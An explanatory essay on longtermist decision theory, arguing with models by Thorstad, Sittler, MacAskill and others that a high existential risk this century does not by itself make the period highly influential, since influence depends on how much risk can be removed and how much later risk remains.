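# Why high existential risk does not by itself make a period highly influential

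## What makes a period risky and what makes it influential

Existential risk is the probability of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), and included cases where humanity survives with its prospects drastically and permanently reduced. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation and an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world. Mathematical models tend to leave such cases out and use "catastrophe" to mean only extinction. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, does this because no further value follows extinction, which keeps the calculations simple.

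The level of risk is the probability of existential catastrophe within a given century. *High risk, low reward* cites three alarming estimates for the present century. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, though people could survive a collapse. The median participant at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%.

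Figures like these do not by themselves show that people alive now have unusual power over everything that comes later. The good that somebody can do about the risk of extinction in their period depends not only on how high the risk is, but also on how much of it anyone can remove and how long the benefit lasts. The thought that people now have such power appeals especially to longtermists, who hold that the long-run future matters a great deal, or even matters most, in deciding what to do. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that many of those who believe the present is uniquely important believe it because they think the risk of extinction is unusually high. Their reasoning fits common sense up to a point, since it is usually right to put more effort into a likely danger than an unlikely one.

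### Parfit's hinge and Sagan's perils

The best-known statements of the claim are by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and for this reason he ranked the ethics of future generations above the rest of moral theory. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he called the present "the hinge of history". He argued that science and technology had never changed the world so fast, and would soon give people even greater powers over their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If people act wisely for a few centuries, he thought, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

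In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) collects these passages and adds a 2015 Oxford talk in which Parfit went further. Parfit said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and humans could also end it. MacAskill also quotes Parfit's practical conclusion from the 2011 book, that "what now matters most is that we avoid ending human history".

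The astronomer Carl Sagan told a similar story about planets in general. In the passage MacAskill reproduces, a species discovers science and gains the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what their members may do and survive "the time of perils", while others perish. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) observed that the first species on Earth able to wipe itself out is also the first able to travel to other planets, and that the same technology brought both abilities. He wrote that "our leverage on the future is high just now", and that someone visiting Earth at a random moment would have less than one chance in ten million of arriving in these few centuries.

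That last step is in question because the one-in-ten-million figure measures how rare the moment is, and a moment can be extremely rare without offering anybody much to do. Parfit's version gets its force from the size of the future after the danger, which he states, and from two things he mostly takes for granted: that acting wisely makes a real difference to whether humanity survives, and that the danger does not come back. MacAskill remarks that Parfit asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it. The 2015 talk does contain one argument, about why the danger would end. Humanity lives on a single planet, where one large asteroid could wipe it out, so the critical period lasts until people have settled elsewhere.

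### Influence as a return on resources

Testing the claim requires a definition of "important" that a person could act on, and MacAskill provides one. He defines the influence of a period (he writes "influentialness") as the expected good that a unit of resources can do when spent directly in that period. Expected good is the average of the good done across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives counts as much as saving 10 for certain. MacAskill used the definition to argue that the present is probably not the most influential time ever. He later retracted part of that conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, but the definition does not depend on the conclusion.

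MacAskill first framed this as a choice in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Suppose a longtermist can give one extra unit of resources to a like-minded altruist in one of two centuries, and the recipient must spend it on direct work rather than invest it. The more influential century is the one the longtermist would rather send it to. Because no currency lasts through all of history, MacAskill suggested measuring resources in megajoules of stored, usable energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

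Influence therefore works like a rate of return. In the economist Philip Trammell's model of when philanthropists should spend, as MacAskill describes it, the good someone does depends on the amount spent, how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and a scale factor that reflects the opportunities of the time. Influence is this scale factor. A person may therefore not be able to achieve much in an eventful century. According to the 2019 post, the twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but an altruist in the seventeenth could have had more effect because there were only a fifth as many people.

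The definition counts what people could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and had the chance to talk him out of politics, but didn't take it. That person was highly influential despite changing nothing. Influence also depends on what people can know. A hunter-gatherer might have lived at a time when one act would shape the whole human future, with no possible way of finding this out. MacAskill calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into expected value. Influence also varies with people's position within a period. A farmer in the Central African Republic cannot reach the opportunities that a rich foundation has.

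In the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill separated two ideas that people tend to confuse when they call a time "influential": that most of the variation in how the future could go gets settled then, and that an extra unit of longtermist resources does the most good then. A century with a 50% chance of extinction settles a lot, but an extra unit of resources may still do little good in it, and decisions about what to do depend on how much good those resources do. Mogensen finds ambiguities in the definition, mainly in the line between spending and investing, but they do not affect this distinction.

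### MacAskill's two qualifications

MacAskill adds two qualifications to the time of perils view, and together they make up most of the case against inferring high influence directly from high risk.

The view says that existential risk is *unusually* high now, and MacAskill stresses the adverb. If risk is high today but higher still in some later century, that century could matter more. If risk stays high for good, humanity does not, in expectation, have a very long future, and we lose the grounds for thinking that reducing extinction risk is enormously valuable. Getting humanity through one dangerous century would then probably gain it only a few more, because each later century would be just as dangerous.

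The other qualification, which MacAskill calls crucial, is that people must live at a time when they can do an unusual amount to reduce the risk. If extinction were likely and nobody could do anything about it, the time of perils view would be of historical interest but no use in deciding how to act. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* argues that the view makes the present the most influential time only if efforts to reduce the risk are unusually cost-effective, perhaps because so few people are making them. A high risk of extinction does not by itself show that they are.

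### Influence as *d* × *S*

Both qualifications fit into one short formula. Write *r* for the level of risk in the period, and *S* for the value of survival, which is the expected value of everything that follows if humanity avoids the catastrophe. Extinction counts as zero. Before anyone acts, humanity survives the period with probability 1 − *r*, so the future is worth

(1 − *r*) × *S*.

Now somebody spends a unit of resources and lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d*. Humanity survives with probability 1 − *r* + *d*, and the future is worth

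(1 − *r* + *d*) × *S*.

Subtract what the future was worth before from what it is worth now, and what remains is the good that the unit of resources did:

influence = *d* × *S*.

The level of risk this century appears in both lines, so it cancels. It does not affect *S* either, because *S* is the value of the future given that humanity survives this century. *S* is affected by later risk, the probability of catastrophe in each century after this one, so MacAskill's point about permanently high risk concerns *S*. His point about how much people can do concerns *d*.

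The formula measures only the influence that comes from affecting the chance of extinction, and MacAskill's concept is broader. He also discusses enormous influence through lock-in, an event after which somebody's values or power stay fixed for a very long time. His leading example is the arrival of an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. A period could be highly influential because of lock-in even if it carried hardly any risk of extinction. *S* also depends on ethics, not just forecasts. As Greaves notes, the claim that early extinction would be enormously bad follows naturally if the value of a world is the total welfare in it, but is much less secure on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering. On such views, *S* should be lower, perhaps negative.

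The level of risk can still matter. It sets a ceiling on *d*, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. It may also be correlated with *d* or *S*. A large risk might be easier or harder to reduce than a small one, and high risk now might be a sign of high risk later. Any such correlation is an empirical claim that has to be argued for.

One such claim is easy to miss because "reduce" can mean two things. A relative reduction, *f*, cuts risk by a fraction of its level, so going from 20% to 10% and going from 2% to 1% are both reductions of one half. An absolute reduction cuts risk by a number of percentage points, so going from 20% to 19% and going from 2% to 1% are both reductions of one point. The *d* in the formula is absolute, and *d* = *f* × *r*. So if a billion dollars would halve the risk whatever its level, it would remove ten points when the risk is 20% and one point when it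 is 2%, and for the same *S* it would do ten times as much good in the more dangerous period. Much of the inference's appeal probably comes from assuming that a given sum buys the same relative reduction at any level of risk.

This picture depends on two assumptions. The first is that a given amount of money reduces risk by the same fraction whatever the starting level. *High risk, low reward* acknowledges the objection that getting from 20% to 10% may be harder than getting from 2% to 1%. The second is that *S* stays the same when *r* changes, which is false if the same level of risk continues into every later century. In the paper's constant-risk model, the fall in *S* exactly cancels the gain from a higher *r*.

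An example shows how far danger and influence can come apart. The figures are made up, and the arithmetic is not from any published source. In period A the risk of extinction is 50%, a billion dollars removes 0.01 percentage points of it, and survival is worth 5 centuries of human existence, because serious dangers continue afterwards. In period B the risk is 1%, the same sum removes 0.1 percentage points, and survival is worth 1,000 centuries. Written as probabilities, the reductions are 0.0001 and 0.001, so a billion dollars does this much good:

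- Period A: 0.0001 × 5 = 0.0005 centuries, or about 18 days.
- Period B: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 century.

Period B is 2,000 times as influential as period A, although A is 50 times as dangerous. The reduction in risk is 10 times as large in B, and the future is 200 times as long. Changing only the level of risk in A makes no difference unless the risk becomes small enough for the ceiling to matter. At 5%, the billion dollars still buys 18 days, but at 0.005% there would be only half as much risk as the money is supposed to remove.

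For A to match B, the billion would have to cut A's risk by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 30%. Suppose instead that people in each period could eliminate the risk entirely, whatever the cost. Doing so would be worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 centuries in A and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 centuries in B, so even complete success achieves less in the more dangerous period.

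## Why constant high risk does not raise the value of reducing it

The length of the future was an assumption in the comparison of periods A and B, but it can instead be calculated from the level of risk. Counterintuitively, if every century is as dangerous as this one, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does the same amount of good whether the risk is high or low, and cutting it by a percentage point does less good when the risk is high.

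The model behind this result comes from Ord (2014), *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*. Several people had argued that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. Ord found that on a simple and natural model its value is "large, but not overwhelming", and then asked which extra assumptions would make it vast. Thomas Adamczewski, writing as Sittler (2018), developed the model in the manuscript *The expected value of the long-term future*, which separates several quantities that Ord's version combines. Thorstad (2022) named it the Simple Model and extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper that later became *High risk, low reward*.

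### The Simple Model

The Simple Model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk, *r*. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, and that nothing of value follows it. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to the end of that century.

The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

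*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

To derive the right-hand side, call the sum in brackets *T*. Multiplying *T* by 1 − *r* turns each term into the next, so the product is *T* without its first term, 1 − *r*. Therefore (1 − *r*)*T* = *T* − (1 − *r*), which rearranges to *T* = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Even a low constant risk makes the distant future count for little. At 1%, the expected duration is 99 centuries, and Sittler calculates that half of that falls within the first 69. He concludes that unless the risk is extremely low, the value in the model comes mostly from the next hundreds of thousands of years, or at most millions, and hardly at all from the billions after that.

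Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and has no effect on later centuries. The formula from the previous section, influence = *d* × *S*, gives the value of doing this. The cut removes *d* = *f* × *r* of risk. If humanity survives the century, it gets *v* for this century and can expect *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* from the later ones, which adds up to *S* = *v*/*r*. So the cut is worth

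*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of reducing risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% removes ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the reduction is worth half a century. Halving a risk of 2% removes only one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the reduction is again worth half a century. A higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Sittler quotes Ord's remark that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes".

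In the Simple Model, people have the same prospects at the start of every century they reach. If they make this century completely safe, they are certain to get its value and to start the next century with the same prospects they had at the start of this one. They therefore gain the value of exactly one century, whatever the level of risk. If they only partly reduce the risk, they gain part of that value.

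If the reduction is measured in percentage points, a reduction of *d* is worth *dv*/*r*, which falls as the risk rises. Removing one point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 2%. *High risk, low reward* points out that this measure doesn't help those who think high risk makes reduction more valuable, because a given absolute reduction is a hundred times as valuable at 0.2% as at 20%. Since *d* cannot be larger than *r*, an absolute reduction can never be worth more than one century.

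Thorstad uses these results to challenge a pair of beliefs that people often hold together. The first, which he calls existential risk pessimism, is that existential risk this century is very high, say 20%. The second, the astronomical value thesis, is that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. Under the Simple Model, the first belief does not support the second, and the second is false.

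With eight billion people alive, one century still contains 800 billion years of life, so a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 80 billion of those years. According to Sittler, Ord thought the benefit of halving the risk matched the difficulty, since people might have to give up new technologies or live with much stronger surveillance. The model matters more for tiny reductions, which people often defend by pointing to the size of the future. Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth of its level. With the same population, that would be worth less than one year of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

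### This century's risk and later risk

The cancellation depends on using the same number, *r*, for both the risk that people are trying to reduce now and the risk that their descendants will face in every later century. We can write *r*′ for the later risk and keep *r* for this century's.

Sittler's first model separates this century's risk from the risk in each later century, *r*′. If humanity survives this century, it can expect *v* now and *v*(1 − *r*′)/*r*′ afterwards, so *S* = *v*/*r*′. An absolute reduction of *d* in this century's risk is therefore worth *dv*/*r*′. Suppose this century's risk is at least 50%, and someone reduces it by 50 percentage points. This adds one century to humanity's expected duration if later risk is also 50%, but 50 centuries if later risk is 1%. The level of risk cancels out only in Sittler's next step, when he turns to relative reductions and sets the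 two risks equal.

Without that step, a relative reduction is worth

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r*′.

This expression combines Sittler's two steps, though he does not write it out. It gives the following values for a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk:

| | Later risk 20% | Later risk 2% | Later risk 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This century's risk 20%** | 0.1*v* | 1*v* | 20*v* |
| **This century's risk 2%** | 0.01*v* | 0.1*v* | 2*v* |
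| **This century's risk 0.1%** | 0.0005*v* | 0.005*v* | 0.1*v* |

The Simple Model covers only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the value is always 0.1*v. Moving up any column raises the risk this century and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, so the value of the reduction rises in proportion. Moving left along any row raises the risk in later centuries, which lowers the value.

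The surprising result applies to risk that is high in every century, not to a single dangerous century followed by safe ones. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 20 centuries. That is 200 times what the same cut is worth if the risk stays at 20%. The value for a dangerous period of several centuries falls somewhere in between. Thorstad accepts this. He thinks the best way to combine pessimism about risk with the view that reducing it has astronomical value is to suppose that risk will soon fall to a very low level, but he objects that the evidence for such a fall is weak.

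The table also shows that a higher estimate of this century's risk can make reducing it more or less valuable, depending on whether the reason for the higher estimate also applies to later centuries. Someone might think the risk is 2% this century and 0.1% in each later one, then become convinced that this century's risk is really 20%. If the reason is a particular war that might break out this century, the value of a 10% reduction in this century's risk rises tenfold, from 2*v* to 20*v*. If the reason is that technology will always give somebody the means to destroy everybody, the risk is 20% in later centuries too, and the value falls to 0.1*v*, a twentieth of what it was.

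Some of the confusion probably comes from an even simpler calculation, which Ord calls the trivial model. As Sittler describes it, this model multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by 1 − *R*, where *R* is the total risk of extinction along the way. The value of full potential is immense, so even a tiny reduction in *R* appears to outweigh everything else. Sittler warns that people may mistakenly use this century's risk as *R*. Doing so assumes that humanity will be permanently safe after this century, which means setting *r*′ to zero.

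### When later centuries are worth more

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people could be alive, with longer and better lives. That would make survival more valuable, but it would also make constant high risk more damaging.

Thorstad considers two patterns of growth. With linear growth, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. With quadratic growth, it is worth a hundred times as much. Keeping risk the same in every century, a relative reduction in this century's risk is worth *fv*/*r* under linear growth and *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² under quadratic growth. An appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a fixed speed. The results for a 10% relative reduction are below, with the Simple Model in the first row for comparison:

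| Value of each century | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear growth | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | about 5 million *v* |
| Cubic growth | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | about 75 million *v* | about 75 billion *v* |

If the value of each century grows over time, the reduction is worth more at every level of risk, but the increase is much larger when the risk is low. If all centuries are worth the same, the reduction is worth the same at 20% risk as at 0.2%. With linear growth, the reduction is worth 100 times as much at 0.2% risk as at 20%, and with quadratic growth, about 11,000 times as much.

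Growth puts most of the value in later centuries, and under a high constant risk humanity will probably go extinct before reaching them. Harris's *Summary* of the paper describes a race between growing value and accumulating risk. Under linear growth, each century contributes its value multiplied by the chance that humanity survives through the end of it. At 20% risk per century, that contribution is largest in the fourth and fifth centuries, after which the falling chance of survival outweighs the growth. At 0.2%, it keeps rising for about 500 centuries.

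As before, high risk in later centuries lowers the value of reducing risk now. Under linear growth, with current risk *r* and later risk *r*′ treated separately, the value of a reduction is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*′². If risk is 20% in every century, a 10% reduction is worth half a century, as in the table. If risk is 20% now and 0.1% afterwards, the same reduction is worth 20,000 centuries. Growth therefore raises the ratio between the value of reducing a temporary risk and that of reducing a permanent one from 200 to 40,000.

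Fast enough growth in value could offset even a high constant risk. If value grew by 25% or more per century for ever, the expected value of the future would be infinite despite a 20% risk per century. Thorstad thinks that indefinite exponential growth is implausible. If income per person rose by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Sittler adds that physics seems to rule out such growth, and that cubic growth is the best humanity can hope for in the long run. Thorstad doubts even cubic growth, because demographers expect the population to shrink, and because a civilisation would have to be unusually intent on expansion to settle space in every direction for many centuries. Expansion would also have to begin soon to make much difference at a high level of risk.

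### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives, and the discount rate measures how quickly that weight falls. One reason to discount is that people might not be alive to enjoy the benefit. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how extinction risk differs in this respect from each person's own risk of dying.

In their model, humanity faces an extinction risk *M* in every period, and each person also faces a risk *m* of dying from something else. A purely selfish person does not care which of the two kills them, so they multiply the weight of a benefit by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) for each period of waiting. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants multiplies it only by 1 − *M* if births exactly replace deaths, because some of their family will be there to enjoy the benefit as long as humanity exists. A social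 planner who adds up everyone's welfare uses the same long-run discount factor, 1 − *M*, if the population is constant.

This factor is the 1 − *r* of the Simple Model over a shorter period. An annual extinction risk of 0.22% amounts to about 20% per century. At that level, a benefit that arrives in one century has 80% of its full weight, and one that arrives in five centuries has 33%. Some critics of longtermism discount future welfare simply because it lies in the future, which many philosophers find hard to justify. *High risk, low reward* argues that a critic who believes risk is permanently high could instead discount heavily because the people who would benefit may never exist.

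Growiec and Prettner conclude that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they become less patient and so less willing to invest in preventing it, which makes extinction more likely still. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one explanation of why humanity spends so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and dangers from advanced AI. The one exception they allow is that people might still approve a project if they believed it would lower the risk, because they could then revise their estimate back down.

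That exception covers much of what matters here, since the purpose of such a project is to lower the risk. Growiec and Prettner derive discount rates but do not model the decision to buy a reduction in risk. A new numerical example in their framework shows how much the gain depends on the kind of reduction. Suppose that each person has a 1% annual chance of dying from other causes, and that people raise their estimate of the annual extinction risk from 0.2% to 0.4%. For a reduction that lasts one year, a selfish person measures the gain in days of their own life, while a person who cares about all their descendants measures it in months of the family's existence.

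| | Extinction risk 0.2% | Extinction risk 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| **Halving the risk, selfish person** | 30 days | 52 days |
| **Halving the risk, person who cares about all descendants** | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Removing 0.1 percentage points, selfish person** | 30 days | 26 days |
| **Removing 0.1 percentage points, person who cares about all descendants** | 6 months | 3 months |

When the reduction is relative, a higher extinction risk gives the selfish person a *stronger* incentive. If the extinction risk doubles, the amount of risk they can remove also doubles, while their expected future shrinks only a little because their own mortality already makes it short. For the person who cares about all their descendants, the two effects cancel, as in the Simple Model. When the reduction is absolute, a higher risk weakens the incentive for both people. It also weakens the incentive for projects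 that take a long time to work, because humanity may be gone before they do. If the risk is 20% per century throughout, a programme that will halve the risk in the third century from now has only 64% of the value of halving it today. The paradox applies to projects like these, but not to all prevention.

The paradox is also a claim about incentives, while Thorstad's result is about impartial value. People's incentives depend on whose welfare they care about and how high they believe the risk is, and Growiec and Prettner stress that the level of risk is highly speculative. Impartial value counts everyone's welfare, including that of people who do not exist yet. Incentives and impartial value coincide for Growiec and Prettner's social planner, but not for most people. If the public became less willing to pay for prevention after hearing that the risk is high, that would help explain why so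 little prevention takes place, but prevention could still be well worth the money.

### How far the assumptions hold

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists the assumptions behind the basic model. Besides the three that Thorstad states, the model assumes that people reduce risk by a fraction, that the reduction lasts only for this century, and that a century is the shortest unit of time. Because of the last assumption, the model treats a danger in the next ten years the same as one in ninety years' time. Muñoz Morán's own model works in years and lets the risk, the value and the duration of a reduction vary. He keeps the fractional reductions because he finds it realistic that risk becomes harder to remove as less of it remains.

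The cancellation depends most on the assumption that risk is constant, which implies that nothing humanity ever learns or builds will make it safer. At 20% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about one in five billion. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* objects even to a much lower constant risk. If extinction has a one in 10,000 chance each year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³, which the commenter thinks comes close to assuming that a long-lived advanced civilisation is impossible.

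Sittler thinks the plausibility of constant risk depends on what causes the risk. If it comes from a few sources, such as wars between great powers and pandemics, constant risk is implausible. People who had survived another thousand centuries would have strong evidence that their ancestors had dealt with those sources, since otherwise they would probably not be there. The risk per century, given survival so far, should therefore fall. But Sittler also considers Bostrom's comparison of technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it. If the urn never runs out, each new draw can bring a new danger, however well people have handled the old ones. Even a constant risk of one in a million per century would leave about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving for a billion years.

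Nobody knows which picture is right, and this uncertainty affects the value of reducing risk. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, and there is a 90% chance that later risk will also be 20% and a 10% chance that it will be 0.1%. A 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* if later risk is 20% and 20*v* if it is 0.1%, so its expected value is 0.9 × 0.1*v* + 0.1 × 20*v*, or about 2.1*v*. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that later risk is low. It is a mistake to average the later risks first, because putting the average of about 18% into the formula gives only 0.11*v*, about 19 times too little. A commenter on *the discount rate is not zero*, another post on the forum, similarly argues that being unsure whether a permanent danger exists reduces the expected value of the future much less than being certain of a smaller permanent danger with the same average risk.

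This makes the Simple Model less applicable in practice, although its mathematics still holds. Someone who is certain that risk will stay at 20% should accept Thorstad's result, but someone who gives even a modest probability to much safer centuries should put a much higher value on getting through this one. The uncertainty has to be about later risk in particular. If people are unsure how high the risk is but certain that it is the same in every century, a relative reduction is still worth *fv* whichever level is right.

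Thorstad assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. He says in a footnote that many natural ways of including other catastrophes, such as permanent oppression, would not make risk reduction more important, but he does not go through them.

A small extension of the Simple Model supports him up to a point. Suppose a catastrophe leaves behind a world worth *w*, which may be positive or negative, and that the aftermath is the same whenever the catastrophe happens. If the risk is constant, the catastrophe will happen eventually, and preventing it this century only delays it. The total includes *w* either way, so *w* doesn't affect the value of preventing the catastrophe this century. An absolute reduction in risk is still worth *dv*/*r*, and a relative one is still worth *fv*.

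That is no longer true when there are different kinds of catastrophe and people can choose which to prevent. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, half of it from extinction and half from a lasting tyranny so bad that it cancels out the value of ten good centuries. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five more good ones, followed by an even chance of extinction or tyranny. The chance of tyranny subtracts five centuries of value, so the future after this century has an expected value of zero. Removing a percentage point of extinction risk therefore adds no expected value. Removing a percentage point of tyranny risk adds 0.1 centuries, twice what the Simple Model gives for a point of risk at this level. Splitting the percentage point equally between the two risks gives the same value as the Simple Model.

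The value of survival may also depend on events other than catastrophes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating the future as either close to the best possible or close to worthless, partly because different groups may end up dividing its resources. It adds that values and institutions could become locked in during this century. If so, people could raise the value of every later century without lowering the risk of extinction, and doing so would matter most if humanity then survived for a long time. Provided that humanity survives this century, a lasting 1% improvement in each later century is worth about ten centuries at today's value if *r*′ is 0.1%, but only four years if *r*′ is 20%.

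## How much of the risk can be removed

The examples so far have assumed a particular cut in risk, such as halving it or lowering it by one percentage point. In practice, people spend money and effort, which may reduce the risk a lot, a little or not at all. That depends on the risk's reducibility, which determines *d*, the number of percentage points that a unit of resources removes.

### What a unit of resources can buy

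People usually have to know about a danger before they can do much about it, so a dangerous century can be pivotal without being influential, like the time of MacAskill's hunter-gatherer. Suppose an undetected threat carries a 30% chance of extinction, and a precaution that takes few resources would remove it. If nobody has reason to choose that precaution over a thousand others, a unit of resources does little expected good.

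The risk a person can expect to remove also depends on how likely they are to pick the right project. MacAskill compares someone who has a 60% chance of choosing the best use for a unit of resources with someone who has an 80% chance. If the best use is worth 1 and the alternative is worth nothing, the first person should give the resources to the second, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 in value. Similarly, if the right project removes one percentage point of risk and the wrong one removes none, *d* is 0.6 points for the first person and 0.8 for the second, although both face the same danger.

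Some measures reduce existential risk even from unknown causes. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a "red team" exercise about a chapter of Ord's 2020 book, recommends spending more on resilience, for example on supplies of food, water, medicine and shelter that would keep a small population alive after almost any disaster.

Knowing the cause of a risk doesn't help if there is no way to act on it. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, report from the book that no method yet devised for deflecting asteroids would work on one big enough to cause human extinction. But deflection is only one way to survive an asteroid. Howes (2021), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, describes a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg that splits the probability of extinction into three factors: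 the chance that a disaster begins, the chance that it then grows to a global scale, and the chance that it then kills everybody. If these are 20%, 50% and 10%, the probability of extinction is 1%, and halving any of them reduces it to 0.5%. So people who can't prevent a disaster may still be able to reduce the risk by storing food. Howes isn't sure how many threats pass through stages like these, and suspects that the ones that don't are intractable.

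MacAskill suggests applying the concept of influence to "person-times", meaning a particular person at a particular time, because people differ in their access to the means of reducing risk, as his farmer and a rich foundation do. The type of resource also matters. If the only obstacle to a treaty is the reluctance of two governments, a diplomat may have a large *d* while a donor to research has almost none.

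Finally, *d* depends on how much other people have already done. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits of working on it often grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling adds roughly the same benefit. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives the example of an economically efficient fusion reactor. If people cannot guess the cost even to the nearest factor of ten, they may think success is as likely to come when total spending rises from $1 million to $2 million as when it rises from $1 billion to $2 billion. An extra million dollars then does about 1,000 times as much good at the lower level of spending as at the higher.

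### Three assumptions about the level of risk

None of this requires *d* to rise with *r*, the level of risk. Inferring high influence from high risk takes an assumption about how *d* and *r* are related, and there are at least three simple candidates.

One assumption is that each unit of resources removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk. This would suit a danger with many small sources, where each unit eliminates one source and leaves the rest alone. Another assumption is that each unit removes a fixed fraction of the risk. For example, a refuge that would save humanity in one disaster out of twenty, whatever the disaster, would cut the risk by 5% of its existing level.

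The third assumption uses odds. The odds of catastrophe are *r*/(1 − *r*), so a risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: zero at a risk of 50%, positive above it and negative below. On this assumption a unit of resources lowers the log odds by a fixed amount. To turn the shift back into percentage points, write the log odds as ln *r* − ln(1 − *r*). Their slope with respect to *r* is 1/*r* + 1/(1 − *r*), which equals 1/[*r*(1 − *r*)]. For a small shift, therefore,

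*d* = *r*(1 − *r*) × shift.

The table compares the three assumptions, with the figures chosen so that all of them remove 2.5 points at a risk of 50%.

| Level of risk | Fixed 2.5 points | Fixed fraction of 5% | Fixed log-odds shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (all of it) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 4.95 | 0.1 |

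On the first assumption, the level of risk doesn't affect leverage unless there is hardly any risk to remove. On the second, leverage keeps rising with the risk. On the third, leverage peaks at even odds and falls towards zero as catastrophe becomes nearly certain, so someone facing a 99% risk can remove no more risk than someone facing a 1% risk.

The log-odds assumption makes sense if survival depends on whether people's preparations are enough for the difficulty of the problem. Slightly better preparations would probably not change the outcome if the existing ones are far too weak or far more than enough. They are most likely to change it when the existing preparations roughly match the difficulty. If people's uncertainty about the difficulty follows a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve, equal increases in preparation produce exactly equal increases in the log odds of survival.

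That is a reason to expect a peak somewhere in the middle, but not to expect this exact curve. Howes notes that statisticians use log odds mainly because they are mathematically convenient. He wants a scale on which each equal step down is worth the same expenditure, and he finds no good argument that log odds provide one.

Doctors have a similar problem. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* says that a choice between treatments depends on their absolute effects, but that these vary with a patient's baseline risk and doctors usually have to extrapolate them from other groups. Medical researchers can at least run trials in high-risk and low-risk patients to see whether a drug removes the same fraction of the risk in both. Nobody can run such trials for extinction, so the choice between the three assumptions has to rest on an understanding of how a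 particular danger works.

For moderate estimates of risk, the choice between the second and third assumptions matters less than it may seem from the table. A log-odds shift of 0.1 removes nearly a tenth of the risk when the risk is 1%, and about 8% of it at Ord's one in six. Below about 20%, a log-odds shift is therefore much like removing a fixed fraction, and on both assumptions people can remove more risk when the risk is higher. The results differ much more for those who think catastrophe is likely. Even where *d* rises, influence may not, because it also depends on the value of survival. If every later century is as risky as this one, a log-odds shift is worth (1 − *r*)*v* × shift, which falls as the risk rises.

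### Log odds of survival as a goal

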